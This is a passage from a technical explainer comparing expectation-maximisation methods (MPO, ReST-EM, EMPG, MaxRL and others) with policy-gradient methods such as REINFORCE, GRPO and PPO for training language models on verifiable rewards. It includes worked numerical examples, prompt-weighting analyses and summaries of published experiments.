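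Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, used exponential weights to train simulated robot arms. Their rewards were negative costs with no lower limit, so they could not simply rescale them to lie between 0 and 1. The paper writes the exponential transformation as τ × exp(−τr), which falls as r rises, so r must be a cost there. They modelled the arm's motor commands as a Gaussian distribution around a linear function of its state. For such a policy, the M-step is a linear regression that gives better attempts more weight, hence the name reward-weighted regression, and it has an exact solution. They also adjusted the temperature during training, which made learning four times as fast in a one-dimensional example.

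With the exponential, the proof guarantees that EM never lowers the average of exp(r/η), rather than the average reward J. If rewards are 0 or 1, the two guarantees are equivalent, because the average of exp(r/η) equals 1 + J × (exp(1/η) − 1), which rises whenever J does. With graded rewards, a riskier policy can have a higher average exponential but a lower average reward. At η = 0.5, a policy that always earns 0.5 has an average exponential of e ≈ 2.72. A policy that earns 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 otherwise has an average exponential of 0.4 × 7.39 + 0.6 ≈ 3.56, but an average reward of only 0.4.

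### MPO sets the temperature from a KL limit

Choosing η by hand is difficult because its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. If a developer multiplies every reward by 10 and leaves η at 0.5, the weight of A in the running example falls from 0.240 to almost nothing. In *Maximum a Posteriori Policy Optimisation*, Abdolmaleki, Springenberg and colleagues (2018) instead set a limit ε on the KL divergence and compute η from it. The E-step of their method, MPO, maximises the average reward under q while keeping KL(q ‖ π) below ε.

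The solution still has the exponential form. The standard technique of Lagrange multipliers shows that the right temperature is the one that minimises

g(η) = η × ε + η × log Σ π(y) × exp(r(y)/η).

The slope of g is ε − KL(q ‖ π), so g reaches its minimum where the KL divergence equals its limit, ε. Because g is convex and depends on a single number, gradient descent finds the minimum easily. With ε = 0.1, the value that Abdolmaleki and colleagues used, the running example gives η ≈ 1.10 and q = (0.485, 0.343, 0.172). Multiplying the rewards by 10 makes η ten times as large and leaves q unchanged.

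MPO also limits the M-step, because the weights are based on a small number of samples and an unrestricted fit could overfit them. It increases Σ q(y) × log π(y) only as long as KL(old ‖ new) stays below a second limit. If that limit is also 0.1, the model in the running example can move all the way to q, where KL(old ‖ new) is 0.094. Reaching the more aggressive q at η = 0.5 would require a KL divergence of 0.47, so the M-step would stop partway. Abdolmaleki and colleagues found that the second limit made training much more stable. They also set a far stricter limit, of 0.0001, on changes to the spread of their Gaussian policies, so that the policies would not stop exploring too early.

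The original MPO chooses actions one at a time, so it replaces r with a learned estimate of the total future reward after each action. Abdolmaleki and colleagues tested it on 18 simulated control tasks, some harder control tasks and a few Atari games. On an obstacle course for a two-legged walker, it needed about 70,000 attempts to match PPO's performance after roughly a million. Much of this difference probably comes from the learned estimate, which lets MPO reuse old data while PPO has to collect new data. Better evidence for the KL limits comes from a test in which Abdolmaleki and colleagues removed them and rewarded randomness by a fixed amount instead. Training then worked well only if they tuned that amount for each task. Their proof of steady improvement applies to the average reward minus the KL penalty, and only for small steps, so it does not fully cover the practical algorithm.

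### ReST-EM

Singh and colleagues brought the simplest form of EM to large language models. Their method, ReST-EM, repeats the following steps:

1. Sample a fixed number of answers to every training problem from the current model.
2. Score each answer 0 or 1 and discard the wrong ones.
3. Fine-tune the original base model on the correct answers, and stop when the reward on a separate validation set no longer improves.
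4. Use the resulting model to sample answers for the next round.

Singh and colleagues tested the method on PaLM 2, a family of Google models from 2023, using 7,500 training problems from MATH and 2,342 from the introductory part of APPS, a set of programming tasks. The model wrote 32 answers to each MATH problem and 64 to each APPS problem, and the researchers kept at most 10 correct answers per problem. This cap stopped easy problems from dominating the training set. With it, a MATH problem with 30 correct answers counts 5 times as much as one with 2, instead of 15 times as much.

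On MATH, ReST-EM raised test accuracy by 5.94 points for the smaller model and 6.34 points for the larger one. On APPS, the gains were 5.6 and 6.4 points. Singh and colleagues conclude that larger models benefit more, but the gains differ by only 0.4 and 0.8 points, and the experiments were too expensive to repeat. In a separate test on MATH, training on 4,000 questions gave a slightly worse result than training on 2,000, which they attribute to variation between runs. The conclusion about model size therefore needs more support.

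Training on the model's own correct answers also worked better than training on human-written solutions. This was partly because there were more of them, since people had written only one solution per problem. To control for quantity, Singh and colleagues used one solution to each of about 5,000 MATH questions that the model had solved at least once. The model's own solutions still gave better results than the human ones. They suggest this is because the model's solutions are closer to what it would naturally write.

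#### Why each round restarts from the base model

Singh and colleagues restart training each round to limit how far the model drifts while it specialises in one set of problems. The earlier method, ReST, instead continued from the previous round's model. Singh and colleagues compared both approaches on APPS with a smaller PaLM 2 model. The resulting models did about equally well on APPS, but the restarted one did much better on HumanEval, a set of programming problems outside the training data.

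The proof requires the new model to fit the weighted answers at least as well as the previous round's model did. Fine-tuning from the previous model in small enough steps can meet this condition, but restarting from the base model and stopping early based on the validation set may not. The derivation therefore explains ReST-EM's design but does not guarantee improvement from round to round.

#### Why the gains fade

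Accuracy on the training problems rose steadily with each round, but test accuracy did not. On MATH, most of the improvement came in the first round. On APPS, test accuracy fell in the second round. Singh and colleagues suspect overfitting, which is consistent with APPS having less than a third as many training problems as MATH. These results do not contradict the theorem, which covers only the average reward on the training prompts.

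Later rounds still improved accuracy more than extra sampling in the first round did. When Singh and colleagues sampled three times as many answers from the base PaLM 2-L model and trained for a single round, the model reached 40.3% on MATH, compared with 41% after two ordinary rounds and 41.9% after three. One likely reason is that the improved model solves problems that the base model rarely solves, which adds new problems to the training set.

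Later models, such as the GRPO-trained DeepSeekMath, have far exceeded these scores. But DeepSeekMath started from a different base model with extensive mathematical training, so comparing the two results doesn't show which training method is better.

### How related methods choose their answers

Singh and colleagues describe several other methods as forms of EM that differ mainly in the E-step. Expert iteration (2017) uses a search procedure, originally Monte Carlo tree search, to find better answers than the model would give on its own. The Self-Taught Reasoner, or STaR (2022), takes only the model's greedy answer, built by choosing the most probable token at every position. If that answer is wrong, STaR gives the model the correct result and prompts it for reasoning that leads to that result. Reward ranked fine-tuning, or RAFT (2023), samples several answers and keeps the one with the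 highest reward. Reinforced Self-Training, or ReST (2023), keeps every sample whose reward exceeds a threshold and adds human-written answers.

Suppose the model in the running example writes ten answers, of which seven are A, two are B and one is C. The methods would then train on different sets of answers.

| Method | E-step | Training answers in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration | Search guided by the model | B or C, if the search tries both first tokens |
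| STaR | Greedy answer, then a second attempt with a hint | B or C from the second attempt, because the greedy answer is A |
| RAFT | Highest-scoring sample | One of the three correct samples |
| ReST | All samples above a threshold, plus human answers | All three correct samples and any human answer |
| ReST-EM | Correct samples, up to a limit | All three correct samples |

ReST-EM's set matches q* = (0, 2/3, 1/3) here, and RAFT's choice would match it on average if it broke ties at random. STaR's greedy answers do not approximate q*, because greedy decoding produces the same answer every time, regardless of how probable the others are. The hints help with hard problems, but in preliminary experiments Singh and colleagues found that hints greatly increased the number of solutions with a correct result and faulty reasoning. The verifier accepts these solutions, so the M-step then trains the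 model on the faulty reasoning.

ReST raises its threshold over several M-steps on the same samples. This makes sense for graded rewards, such as translation scores, where each increase leaves a smaller and better set. With rewards of 0 and 1, every threshold between them selects the same answers, so ReST-EM needs only one M-step per round.

### EM Policy Gradient

The August 2026 version of Xu's paper applies EM to the kind of training for which developers now usually use GRPO. Xu's method, EM Policy Gradient (EMPG), samples several answers to each question, scores them and then makes one or more updates on the stored batch. It weights each answer's log-probability by a number based on the reward. Unlike GRPO, it does not correct for how the model changes during these updates or use clipping to limit them. Xu justifies both omissions on the grounds that the M-step fits the model to a fixed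 set of weighted answers.

The practical algorithm computes its weights differently from the derivation. It first standardises the rewards in each mini-batch, as GRPO does within a group. It then passes the results through a sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and subtracts the average of those values as a baseline. If 2 of the 8 answers in a mini-batch are correct, the standardised rewards are again 1.732 and −0.577, and the sigmoid turns them into 0.850 and 0.360. Their average over the 8 answers is 0.482, so each correct answer gets a weight of 0.368 and each wrong one gets −0.123.

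The proof does not cover this version, because the E-step must produce a probability distribution, which cannot contain negative weights. An exact E-step would give the wrong answers a weight of zero. A negative weight also leaves the M-step with no natural stopping point, because the objective keeps growing as the probability of a wrong answer approaches zero. After the first update on a stored batch, the answers are off-policy, and subtracting a positive baseline then also pushes the model away from the policy that generated them.

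With rewards of 0 and 1, the practical algorithm is very close to REINFORCE. Standardising the rewards and applying the sigmoid gives every correct answer in the mini-batch one value and every wrong answer another. Subtracting the average of these values then leaves a multiple of the reward minus its mean. In the mini-batch above, each correct answer has three times the weight of each wrong one, with the opposite sign, as in GRPO. The remaining differences from GRPO are that EMPG averages over a mini-batch that can contain several questions and omits the correction and the clipping.

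Xu compared EMPG with GRPO on four Qwen2.5 models, using GSM8K and about 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. Both methods used the same learning rate, batch size and optimiser. The scores are percentages.

| Starting model | GSM8K, EMPG | GSM8K, GRPO | Hard MATH, EMPG | Hard MATH, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.4 | 73.9 | 57.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 88.8 | 86.7 | 74.2 | 73.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 91.8 | 0.4 | 79.4 | 75.5 |
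| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | 95.2 | 94.0 | 80.8 | 81.6 |

The GRPO score of 0.4% comes from a run that failed to learn. GRPO worked on the same model with the MATH problems, so the failure is probably due more to a poor setting for that run than to a general weakness of the method. In the other seven comparisons, EMPG leads in six by 0.5 to 3.9 points and trails in one by 0.8. Each score is an average over the last ten saved versions of the model, which reduces the noise at the end of a run but does not show how much the result would vary if Xu repeated the training. EMPG therefore appears to have roughly matched GRPO in these tests.

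EMPG also produced shorter answers. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, they settled at about 120 to 180 tokens, compared with 200 to 500 for GRPO. Xu attributes this to more efficient reasoning, but another possible cause is that EMPG's formula does not divide by the length of each answer. Liu and colleagues had already linked that division to long wrong answers. Xu did not test each difference between EMPG and GRPO separately, so neither the accuracy nor the length results can be credited to EM itself.

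### EM without known answers

In ReST-EM and EMPG, a program can check every training answer. *TEMPO* (Zhang, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses EM for questions whose correct answers are unknown. It first trains a value model on questions with known answers to estimate the probability that an answer is correct. This estimate replaces r in the weights. TEMPO then alternates between retraining the value model on the questions with known answers (the E-step) and updating the language model on the questions without them (the M-step).

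The retraining matters because the language model changes and begins to write answers unlike those the value model learned from. When Zhang and colleagues left the value model fixed, progress stalled after about 100 rounds, while the full method continued to improve. On AIME 2024, TEMPO raised the accuracy of Alibaba's Qwen3-14B from 42.3% to 65.8% and that of OLMO3-7B, another open model, from 33.0% to 51.1%. But the models had trained on those questions, though without seeing the answers. On AIME 2026, which was kept out of training, the gains were only 0.7 and 3.4 points, respectively. TEMPO also subtracts a baseline in its M-step, and Zhang and colleagues do not claim that it is guaranteed to converge.

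*Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (Li, Nijkamp and colleagues, 2026) extends the E-step to written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages. The same network acts as both teacher and student. The teacher receives the feedback on an answer, and the E-step trains it to tell successful answers from failed ones. The student receives only the question, and the M-step moves its token probabilities towards the teacher's. This M-step reduces KL(student ‖ teacher), whereas standard EM reduces KL(q ‖ model), so the proof of steady improvement does not carry over. Li and colleagues report better results than ordinary training on verifier rewards for scientific reasoning and programming. They found that training on the verifier's score alone still worked best for difficult mathematics and for base models with no earlier fine-tuning.

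## When do the two approaches differ, and which learns more?

For a single prompt, EM and REINFORCE start by updating the model in the same direction. Their updates differ as training continues on the same answers, because EM does not correct for changes in the model and most EM methods ignore wrong answers. With many prompts, the methods can also differ in how much weight they give each prompt.

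### The first step is the same

The M-step increases Σ q*(y) × log π(y), where q*(y) is the old model's π(y) × r(y) / J. Before the first update, the old and new models are identical, so the gradient is

Σ q*(y) × ∇ log π(y) = (1/J) × Σ π(y) × r(y) × ∇ log π(y) = ∇J / J = ∇ log J.

The sum in the middle is REINFORCE's formula for ∇J, and the last equality is the derivative of a logarithm. In the running example, the M-step's gradient for the three logits is q* − π, or (0, 0.667, 0.333) − (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) = (−0.7, 0.467, 0.233). This is the earlier REINFORCE gradient, (−0.21, 0.14, 0.07), divided by 0.3.

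With only one prompt, dividing by J just makes the step larger, and a developer could undo it by lowering the learning rate.

### Training longer on the same answers

Suppose a few updates on the starting model's answers have moved the model from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1). The M-step's target is still (0, 2/3, 1/3), so its gradient is now (−0.4, 0.167, 0.233). It raises C more than B because C is further below its target. The policy gradient at the new model, divided by the new J of 0.6, is (−0.4, 0.333, 0.067). It raises B more because B is now five times as common as C. Both methods reduce A equally, but EM moves the ratio of B to C back towards the original 2 to 1, while the policy gradient increases it further.

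A policy-gradient method can get the right gradient from old answers by multiplying each answer's contribution by its importance ratio, which is its current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. The importance ratio is 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for B and 0.1/0.1 = 1 for C, so the 2-to-1 ratio of B to C in the old sample becomes 5-to-1. Xu points out that the importance ratio is the only difference between the M-step gradient and the policy gradient on old answers.

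EM needs no such correction because its target is fixed. But until the next E-step, the model gets no feedback on answers it has started to write since producing the batch, including new mistakes.

### How much each prompt counts

The division by J matters when there are several prompts. If rewards are 0 or 1, J for one prompt is p, the model's success rate on that prompt. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, show that REINFORCE, GRPO and rejection sampling each follow the gradient of an increasing function of p. For REINFORCE the function is p itself, and for GRPO it is approximately the arcsine of √p. Rejection sampling approximately maximises log p if it averages over each prompt's correct answers. The slope of the function is the weight that multiplies ∇p. The table gives these weights for very large groups of answers.

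| Success rate p | REINFORCE: 1 | GRPO: 1/√(p(1 − p)) | Per-prompt EM: 1/p |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 4.59 | 20 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 2.18 | 3.33 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 4.59 | 1.05 |

The size of an update depends on ∇p as well as the weight, and ∇p is small when p is close to 0 or 1. If a single logit controls whether the answer is right or wrong, ∇p is p(1 − p), which is 0.0475 for both a hard prompt with p = 5% and an easy one with p = 95%. REINFORCE then pushes the logit by 0.0475 on either prompt, and GRPO pushes it by 0.22. Per-prompt EM pushes it by 0.95 on the hard prompt and 0.05 on the easy one.

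Some EM methods, such as ReST-EM, instead give every prompt a weight of 1, as REINFORCE does. ReST-EM's loss adds up the log-probabilities of the correct answers without dividing by how many each prompt has. A prompt with a 95% success rate supplies 19 times as many correct answers as one with a 5% success rate, which cancels the factor of 1/p. *DeepSeekMath* writes the gradient of rejection-sampling fine-tuning in the same unnormalised form.

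ReST-EM's limit of 10 correct answers per problem moves it partway back to per-prompt EM. With 32 samples, a problem usually reaches the limit if the model's success rate on it, p, is above about 31%. Above that rate, the problem's weight falls roughly in proportion to 1/p, so a problem with a 95% success rate gets about a third of the weight of a hard one.

Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer any of these functions to p itself. A model flexible enough to answer every question correctly reaches the same optimum under all of them, so the choice affects only how training gets there and what it gives up if the model can't. Tajwar and colleagues (2026), in *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, favour log p. They argue that if backpropagation could pass through the sampled reasoning, developers would train with cross-entropy on the correct final answer, which maximises log p.

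Davis and Recht object that log p is a likelihood in the usual sense only when a prompt has a single correct answer. The objection is weaker for a mathematics problem with one numerical result, because Tajwar and colleagues treat the reasoning as unobserved and add up the probabilities of all the reasoning chains that lead to that result. It is stronger for programming, where many different programs can pass the same tests.

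### Maximum likelihood with a limited number of samples

No method can give a prompt a weight of 1/p until the model has answered it correctly. Davis and Recht describe one way around this, which is to keep sampling until the model has written a fixed number of correct answers. But at a success rate of 1%, each correct answer takes 100 attempts on average.

Tajwar and colleagues' method, MaxRL, keeps the group size fixed at N. In its basic form, it averages the gradients of the correct answers, dividing by their number where REINFORCE divides by N, and skips the prompt if there are none. Whenever the group contains a correct answer, this average is an unbiased estimate of ∇ log p. The group contains one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ, so the prompt's average weight is

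(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ) / p.

For p = 0.05, the weight is 1 with one answer, 6.7 with 8, 11.2 with 16 and almost exactly 20 with 128. MaxRL's weighting therefore moves from REINFORCE's towards per-prompt EM's as the number of answers grows.

Tajwar and colleagues explain the same result through pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. The gradient of log p is the gradient of pass@1, plus half the gradient of pass@2, plus a third of the gradient of pass@3, and so on. REINFORCE uses only the first term, while MaxRL uses the first N, where N is the group size. A larger group therefore changes MaxRL's objective, whereas it only gives REINFORCE a less noisy estimate of the same objective. The follow-up *RL2ML* (2026) keeps this exact match between group size and objective.

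The practical version of MaxRL subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides the result by that mean. With 2 correct answers out of 8, a correct answer has an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.25 = 3 and a wrong one has −1, the same 3-to-1 ratio as in RLOO and GRPO. MaxRL is therefore a policy-gradient method that learns from wrong answers but weights prompts approximately as EM does.

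Tajwar and colleagues first tested MaxRL on image classification, where cross-entropy training follows the exact gradient of log p. With enough samples per image, MaxRL closely matched cross-entropy training, while REINFORCE made no meaningful progress from its low starting accuracy. In a maze task with a million different training mazes, MaxRL with 4 attempts per maze did better than RLOO with 128, and MaxRL with 16 did better than GRPO with 128.

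MaxRL's advantage can take time to appear. In one experiment, a 360-million-parameter model was trained repeatedly on GSM8K. GRPO and RLOO reached their best accuracy after about 10 passes through the data, and MaxRL overtook them only after about 30.

Further experiments used Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base, trained on about 50,000 mathematics problems with 16 answers per prompt. MaxRL matched or beat GRPO on four benchmarks. Its advantage was largest when the models could make many attempts and a perfect verifier picked out the correct ones. In that setting, it was 2.3 to 19.2 times as efficient as GRPO. Every method trained on-policy, so these experiments are fairly direct evidence about prompt weighting, but they do not test the long training on fixed answers typical of EM. MaxRL also currently requires rewards of 0 or 1.

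### Pushing down wrong answers

When training is on-policy, correct and wrong answers carry the same information on average. Since the gradients of log π(y) average to zero over all the model's answers,

p × (average gradient over correct answers) = −(1 − p) × (average gradient over wrong answers).

When answers are sampled from the current model, raising the probability of correct answers and lowering the probability of wrong ones change the model in the same direction on average. With only a few samples, doing both reduces noise, which is what a baseline does. When the answers come from a different policy (off-policy training), the two directions no longer match, and lowering the probability of wrong answers can damage the model.

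Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025), in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, explain why. Suppose correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones −1, and training continues on answers from the original model without importance ratios. In the running example, it then maximises

0.2 × ln π(B) + 0.1 × ln π(C) − 0.7 × ln π(A).

As with EMPG's negative weights, the term for A grows without limit as π(A) falls. It is 3.2 when π(A) is 0.01 and 9.7 when π(A) is one in a million. Even at π(A) = 0.01, where there is almost nothing left to gain, the term pushes A's logit down at a rate of 0.7 × 0.99 ≈ 0.69. On-policy, the rate would be 0.01 × 0.99 ≈ 0.01, because the model would write A only 1% of the time. A language model uses the same weights for all its answers, so continuing to push one answer down can eventually disrupt the others.

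The remedy of Le Roux and colleagues, TOPR, treats correct and wrong answers differently:

- A correct answer always has a weight of 1, as in supervised fine-tuning.
- A wrong answer is weighted by its importance ratio, up to a maximum of 1.

When π(A) has fallen from 0.7 to 0.01, A's importance ratio is about 0.014, which reduces the push from 0.69 to 0.01. With this ratio, the objective has an upper limit. The ratio is not applied to correct answers because they can also become rare during training. If C's probability fell from 0.1 to 0.01, the ratio would cut its weight to a tenth just when training should be raising that probability.

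Le Roux and colleagues tested TOPR by training Meta's 2024 model Llama 3 8B on a fixed set of its own answers to GSM8K problems. Uncorrected REINFORCE improved at first and then collapsed, and by the end most of its outputs did not state an answer in the required form. PPO soon stopped improving. TOPR kept improving, and removing the wrong answers from its training data made the model substantially less accurate.

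The best results came when correct answers made up only 10% to 20% of the effective training data. Le Roux and colleagues then applied this over several rounds of sampling, keeping one correct answer per problem and filling the rest of the batch with wrong ones. This raised accuracy on GSM8K to 79.6%, compared with 75.4% for ordinary sampling. The method helped less in the early rounds on the harder MATH problems, where each of the few correct answers was valuable.

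Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *NFT*, learn from failures while staying within supervised learning. They start from the fact that the old model is a mixture of its correct answers, with weight p, and its wrong answers, with weight 1 − p. In the running example, (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is 0.3 × (0, 2/3, 1/3) + 0.7 × (1, 0, 0). If the new model is meant to match the correct part, subtracting it from the old model gives a prediction of the wrong part:

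predicted probability of a wrong answer = (π_old(y) − p × π_new(y)) / (1 − p).

Training on a wrong answer raises this predicted probability, which lowers the answer's probability under the new model. For A, the predicted probability starts at (0.7 − 0.3 × 0.7)/0.7 = 0.7 and rises to 1 when the new model never gives A. Its logarithm therefore stops at zero, and the downward push on A's probability fades. Chen and colleagues show that on-policy NFT has exactly the same gradient as GRPO if each prompt has a suitable weight.

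### Rejection sampling close to GRPO

Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*, found only a small difference between GRPO and training on correct answers alone. In each round, the current model wrote 4 answers to each of 1,024 problems from a collection of about 860,000 mathematics problems. Their version of RAFT trained the model on only the correct answers. A second version, RAFT++, added importance ratios and clipping, which removes the gradient once a ratio has moved too far from 1.

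The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, as a percentage, for two models from 2024.

| Method | Training answers | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | none | 23.6 | 13.1 |
| RAFT | correct only | 52.3 | 25.9 |
| RAFT++ | correct only | 56.1 | 27.6 |
| REINFORCE | correct and wrong | 53.9 | 24.2 |
| PPO | correct and wrong | 52.5 | 26.9 |
| GRPO | correct and wrong | 56.3 | 28.4 |

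RAFT++ came within 0.2 and 0.8 points of GRPO, while plain RAFT, which is closer to EM, trailed GRPO by 4.0 and 2.5 points. RAFT++ adds importance ratios and clipping, which make it essentially a policy-gradient method with rewards of 1 and 0 and no baseline. Its result therefore shows that a policy gradient can do well without training on wrong answers, rather than that EM can match a policy gradient.

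RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO at first, then slowed after about 100 rounds. By then its entropy, a measure of how spread out its next-token probabilities are, had fallen much further than GRPO's. Xiong and colleagues suggest that training on wrong answers helps the model keep exploring.

Training on wrong answers did not always help. The REINFORCE runs used rewards of 1 and −1 without a baseline, so if all four answers to a problem were wrong, training made all four less likely. Removing these problems improved REINFORCE more than any other single change, and Xiong and colleagues conclude that GRPO's main advantage is that it ignores them. Their explanation is incomplete, because subtracting the group's mean reward also gives these problems zero weight, and that change alone did not help in their tests.

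### GRPO well ahead on a small set of prompts

*Is It RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) reports a much larger difference. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on generated counting problems. In each problem, the model must filter and transform a range of integers in several steps to find a single number, such as the median of what remains. The main comparison used 73 training prompts that the starting model had solved between 1 and 7 times in 8 attempts, so that every prompt was likely to give GRPO a useful signal.

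For rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the starting model wrote 192 answers to each prompt in a single round, then trained on the correct ones for four passes. At each of its 300 steps, GRPO sampled 8 answers to each of 8 prompts from the current model and made one update. Chaudhry tuned the learning rate and number of passes for rejection sampling but used a single existing recipe for GRPO, which should have favoured rejection sampling. He trained each version three times and set out his main predictions before training began.

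GRPO scored 77.8% on 300 test problems, while rejection sampling scored 66.9%, slightly below the starting model's 67.3%. GRPO still led by 7.8 points when Chaudhry counted all of its answers that were cut off at the length limit as wrong and all of rejection sampling's as correct. GRPO sampled more answers (19,200 compared with 14,016), but this probably doesn't explain its lead, because it also led by 8.4 and 9.2 points with two other sets of 100 prompts, where both methods sampled 19,200 answers.

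Chaudhry then repeated rejection sampling for three rounds, sampling from the latest model each time. Accuracy rose to 70.1%, which recovered 3.2 of the 10.9 points, or about 30%. That share is uncertain because running the same model on a different machine changed its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. Repeated sampling also involved more updates and more correct answers to train on, so fresher samples may not account for the whole gain.

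Several differences together account for the remaining 7.7 points. GRPO learned from wrong answers, refreshed its samples 300 times instead of 3, and used a larger learning rate. It also gave hard prompts more influence. In one of the 100-prompt sets, hard prompts made up 34% of the prompts but supplied only 595 of the 7,961 correct answers (about 7%), because Chaudhry did not limit the number of answers per prompt. After training on that set, GRPO solved 58% of the hard test problems. The starting model solved 29%, and no model trained with a single round of rejection sampling solved more than 30%. A limit like ReST-EM's might narrow the gap, but Chaudhry did not test one.

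### Why the two experiments disagree

Chaudhry's rejection sampling had far less new information to learn from than that of Xiong and colleagues.

| | Xiong and colleagues | Chaudhry |
|---|---|---|
| Available training prompts | about 860,000 | 73 or 100 |
| Answers per prompt | 4 each round | 192 once, or 64 in each of three rounds |
| Source of answers | current model each round | starting model, or latest model in each of three rounds |
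| Best successes-only method's gap to GRPO | 0.2 and 0.8 points | 7.7 points on the 73 prompts |

The results are compatible if training only on correct answers works well with many prompts and frequent sampling, but poorly with repeated training on a few prompts. This explanation is not established, because the experiments also differ in models, tasks and the use of importance ratios and clipping. Chaudhry trained with LoRA, which updates small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. He did not run a direct test, which would use rejection sampling on the same prompts with fresh answers at every step.

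Chen and colleagues' comparison is larger, with Qwen models of 7 and 32 billion parameters. Rejection sampling trailed GRPO and DAPO even though it drew new answers in every round. NFT, which also uses supervised learning but includes wrong answers, matched or beat GRPO and DAPO. Chen and colleagues attribute most of rejection sampling's gap to its discarding of wrong answers. Together with Le Roux and colleagues' test on fixed answers, this is the best evidence that training on wrong answers helps. It also suggests that a supervised loss does not by itself make a method learn less.

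Chaudhry's results also limit what "learning more" means. He gave each model 64 attempts at each of 100 test problems and counted how many it solved at least once.

| Model | Average accuracy of one sampled answer | Solved within 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 42.5% | 98.0% |
| Rejection sampling, one round | 51.2% | 95.3% |
| Rejection sampling, three rounds | 58.5% | 96.7% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 96.7% |

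GRPO made the model much more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, but did not increase the number it could solve at least once. The starting model could already solve 98% of the problems, so this test could hardly have detected an increase. On harder mathematics problems, Tajwar and colleagues found that MaxRL increased the share solved within many attempts, relative to the starting model, in 7 of 8 combinations of model and benchmark. Formatting may also explain part of the improvement in single-answer accuracy. When Chaudhry rewarded the model only for finishing with a clearly stated answer, right or wrong, its single-answer accuracy rose to 60.3%, higher than with either version of rejection sampling.

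## How far should one update move the model?

Generating long answers takes a lot of time and compute, so developers usually make several updates from each batch. Some pass over the whole batch more than once, as Ziegler and colleagues did, while others split it into parts and make one update from each. In both cases, only the first update is on-policy. As the model moves away from the sampling policy, the rewards in the batch become a worse guide to the answers the model would write now. Trust regions and clipping are two ways to limit this movement.

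### Why old answers are only a local guide

To reuse a batch, the training code multiplies each token's advantage by an importance ratio computed for that token, not for the whole answer. The average of these products over the batch is the surrogate objective. At the start every ratio is 1, and the surrogate has the same gradient as the expected reward J. As the model moves away from that starting point, the surrogate can become a very poor approximation of J, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and the surrogate only adds up the effects of changing each token separately.

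Suppose an answer is correct only if both of its tokens are right, and the model gets each one right with probability 0.5, so J is 0.25. An update raises the first probability to 0.55 and lowers the second to 0.45. The surrogate adds a 10% gain to a 10% loss and predicts no change, but J falls by 0.0025, to 0.2475. If the probabilities instead move to 0.9 and 0.1, a shift 8 times as large, the surrogate still predicts no change, but J falls by 0.16, to 0.09, so the error is 64 times as large.

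Without a limit on the size of an update, the optimiser moves the model far beyond the region where the surrogate objective is accurate. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues report in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017) that taking repeated steps on the same data often led to updates so large that they damaged the policy.

### TRPO limits the average KL divergence

Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), in *Trust Region Policy Optimization*, proved a lower bound on the new policy's performance:

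J(new) ≥ surrogate's estimate of J(new) − C × (largest KL(old ‖ new) in any state).

For a language model, a state is the prompt plus the tokens so far. If an update raises the right-hand side above J(old), J must rise too. But C, which equals 4εγ/(1 − γ)², can be very large. Here ε is the largest advantage and γ is the discount factor, which sets how quickly later rewards lose weight. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, C is 39,600, and a penalty that heavy allows only very small steps.

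Language-model training usually has no discounting, so γ is 1 and this C is infinite. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Qi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) derives a version of the bound for answers of at most T tokens. It replaces the KL term with a penalty of 2T(T − 1) times the largest reward times the square of the largest total variation. Total variation is half the sum of the absolute changes in the next-token probabilities. For 1,000 tokens, rewards of 0 or 1 and a total variation of 0.001 at every position, the penalty is about 2. The surrogate's predicted gain is at most 1, so the bound does not guarantee any improvement. The theory supports limiting the update but does not give a usable value for the limit.

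TRPO therefore turns the penalty into a constraint with an adjustable limit δ. It maximises the surrogate while keeping the average of KL(old ‖ new) over the visited states below δ. A separate limit for every state would be impractical, and the average worked about as well in experiments. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) later showed that the average limit also gives a bound, depending on δ, on the worst-case fall in performance. In the running example, δ = 0.01 would let an exact update raise J from 0.30 to about 0.37, and δ = 0.18 would let it reach 0.60. MPO's M-step has the same kind of limit.

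For small steps, the KL divergence grows approximately with the square of the change in the weights. *EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) uses this approximation to study a penalty that keeps the model close to a moving average of its own weights. TRPO uses it to find its update, but has to solve a constrained problem each time. This requires information about curvature as well as the gradient, and is hard for a large network.

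### PPO's clipped objective

PPO needs only ordinary gradients. For each token it maximises

min( ratio × advantage, clip(ratio, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × advantage ),

where clip replaces a ratio outside the range with the nearest end of the range, and ε is now the width of the range, often 0.2. GRPO uses the same rule with its own advantages. The table shows which way the gradient pushes the token's probability.

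| Ratio | Positive advantage | Negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | up | no gradient |
| Between 0.8 and 1.2 | up | down |
| Above 1.2 | no gradient | down |

Inside the range, both terms in the formula are equal and the token gets its normal gradient. Outside it, the minimum removes the gradient only if the ratio has already moved in the direction the advantage favours. Take a token with an advantage of 1. At a ratio of 1.3, the minimum of 1.3 and 1.2 is 1.2, a constant, so the gradient is zero and doesn't raise the token's probability further. At a ratio of 0.7, the minimum of 0.7 and 0.8 is 0.7, which still depends on the weights, so the gradient can restore the probability of a good token that has become rarer, perhaps as a side effect of other updates.

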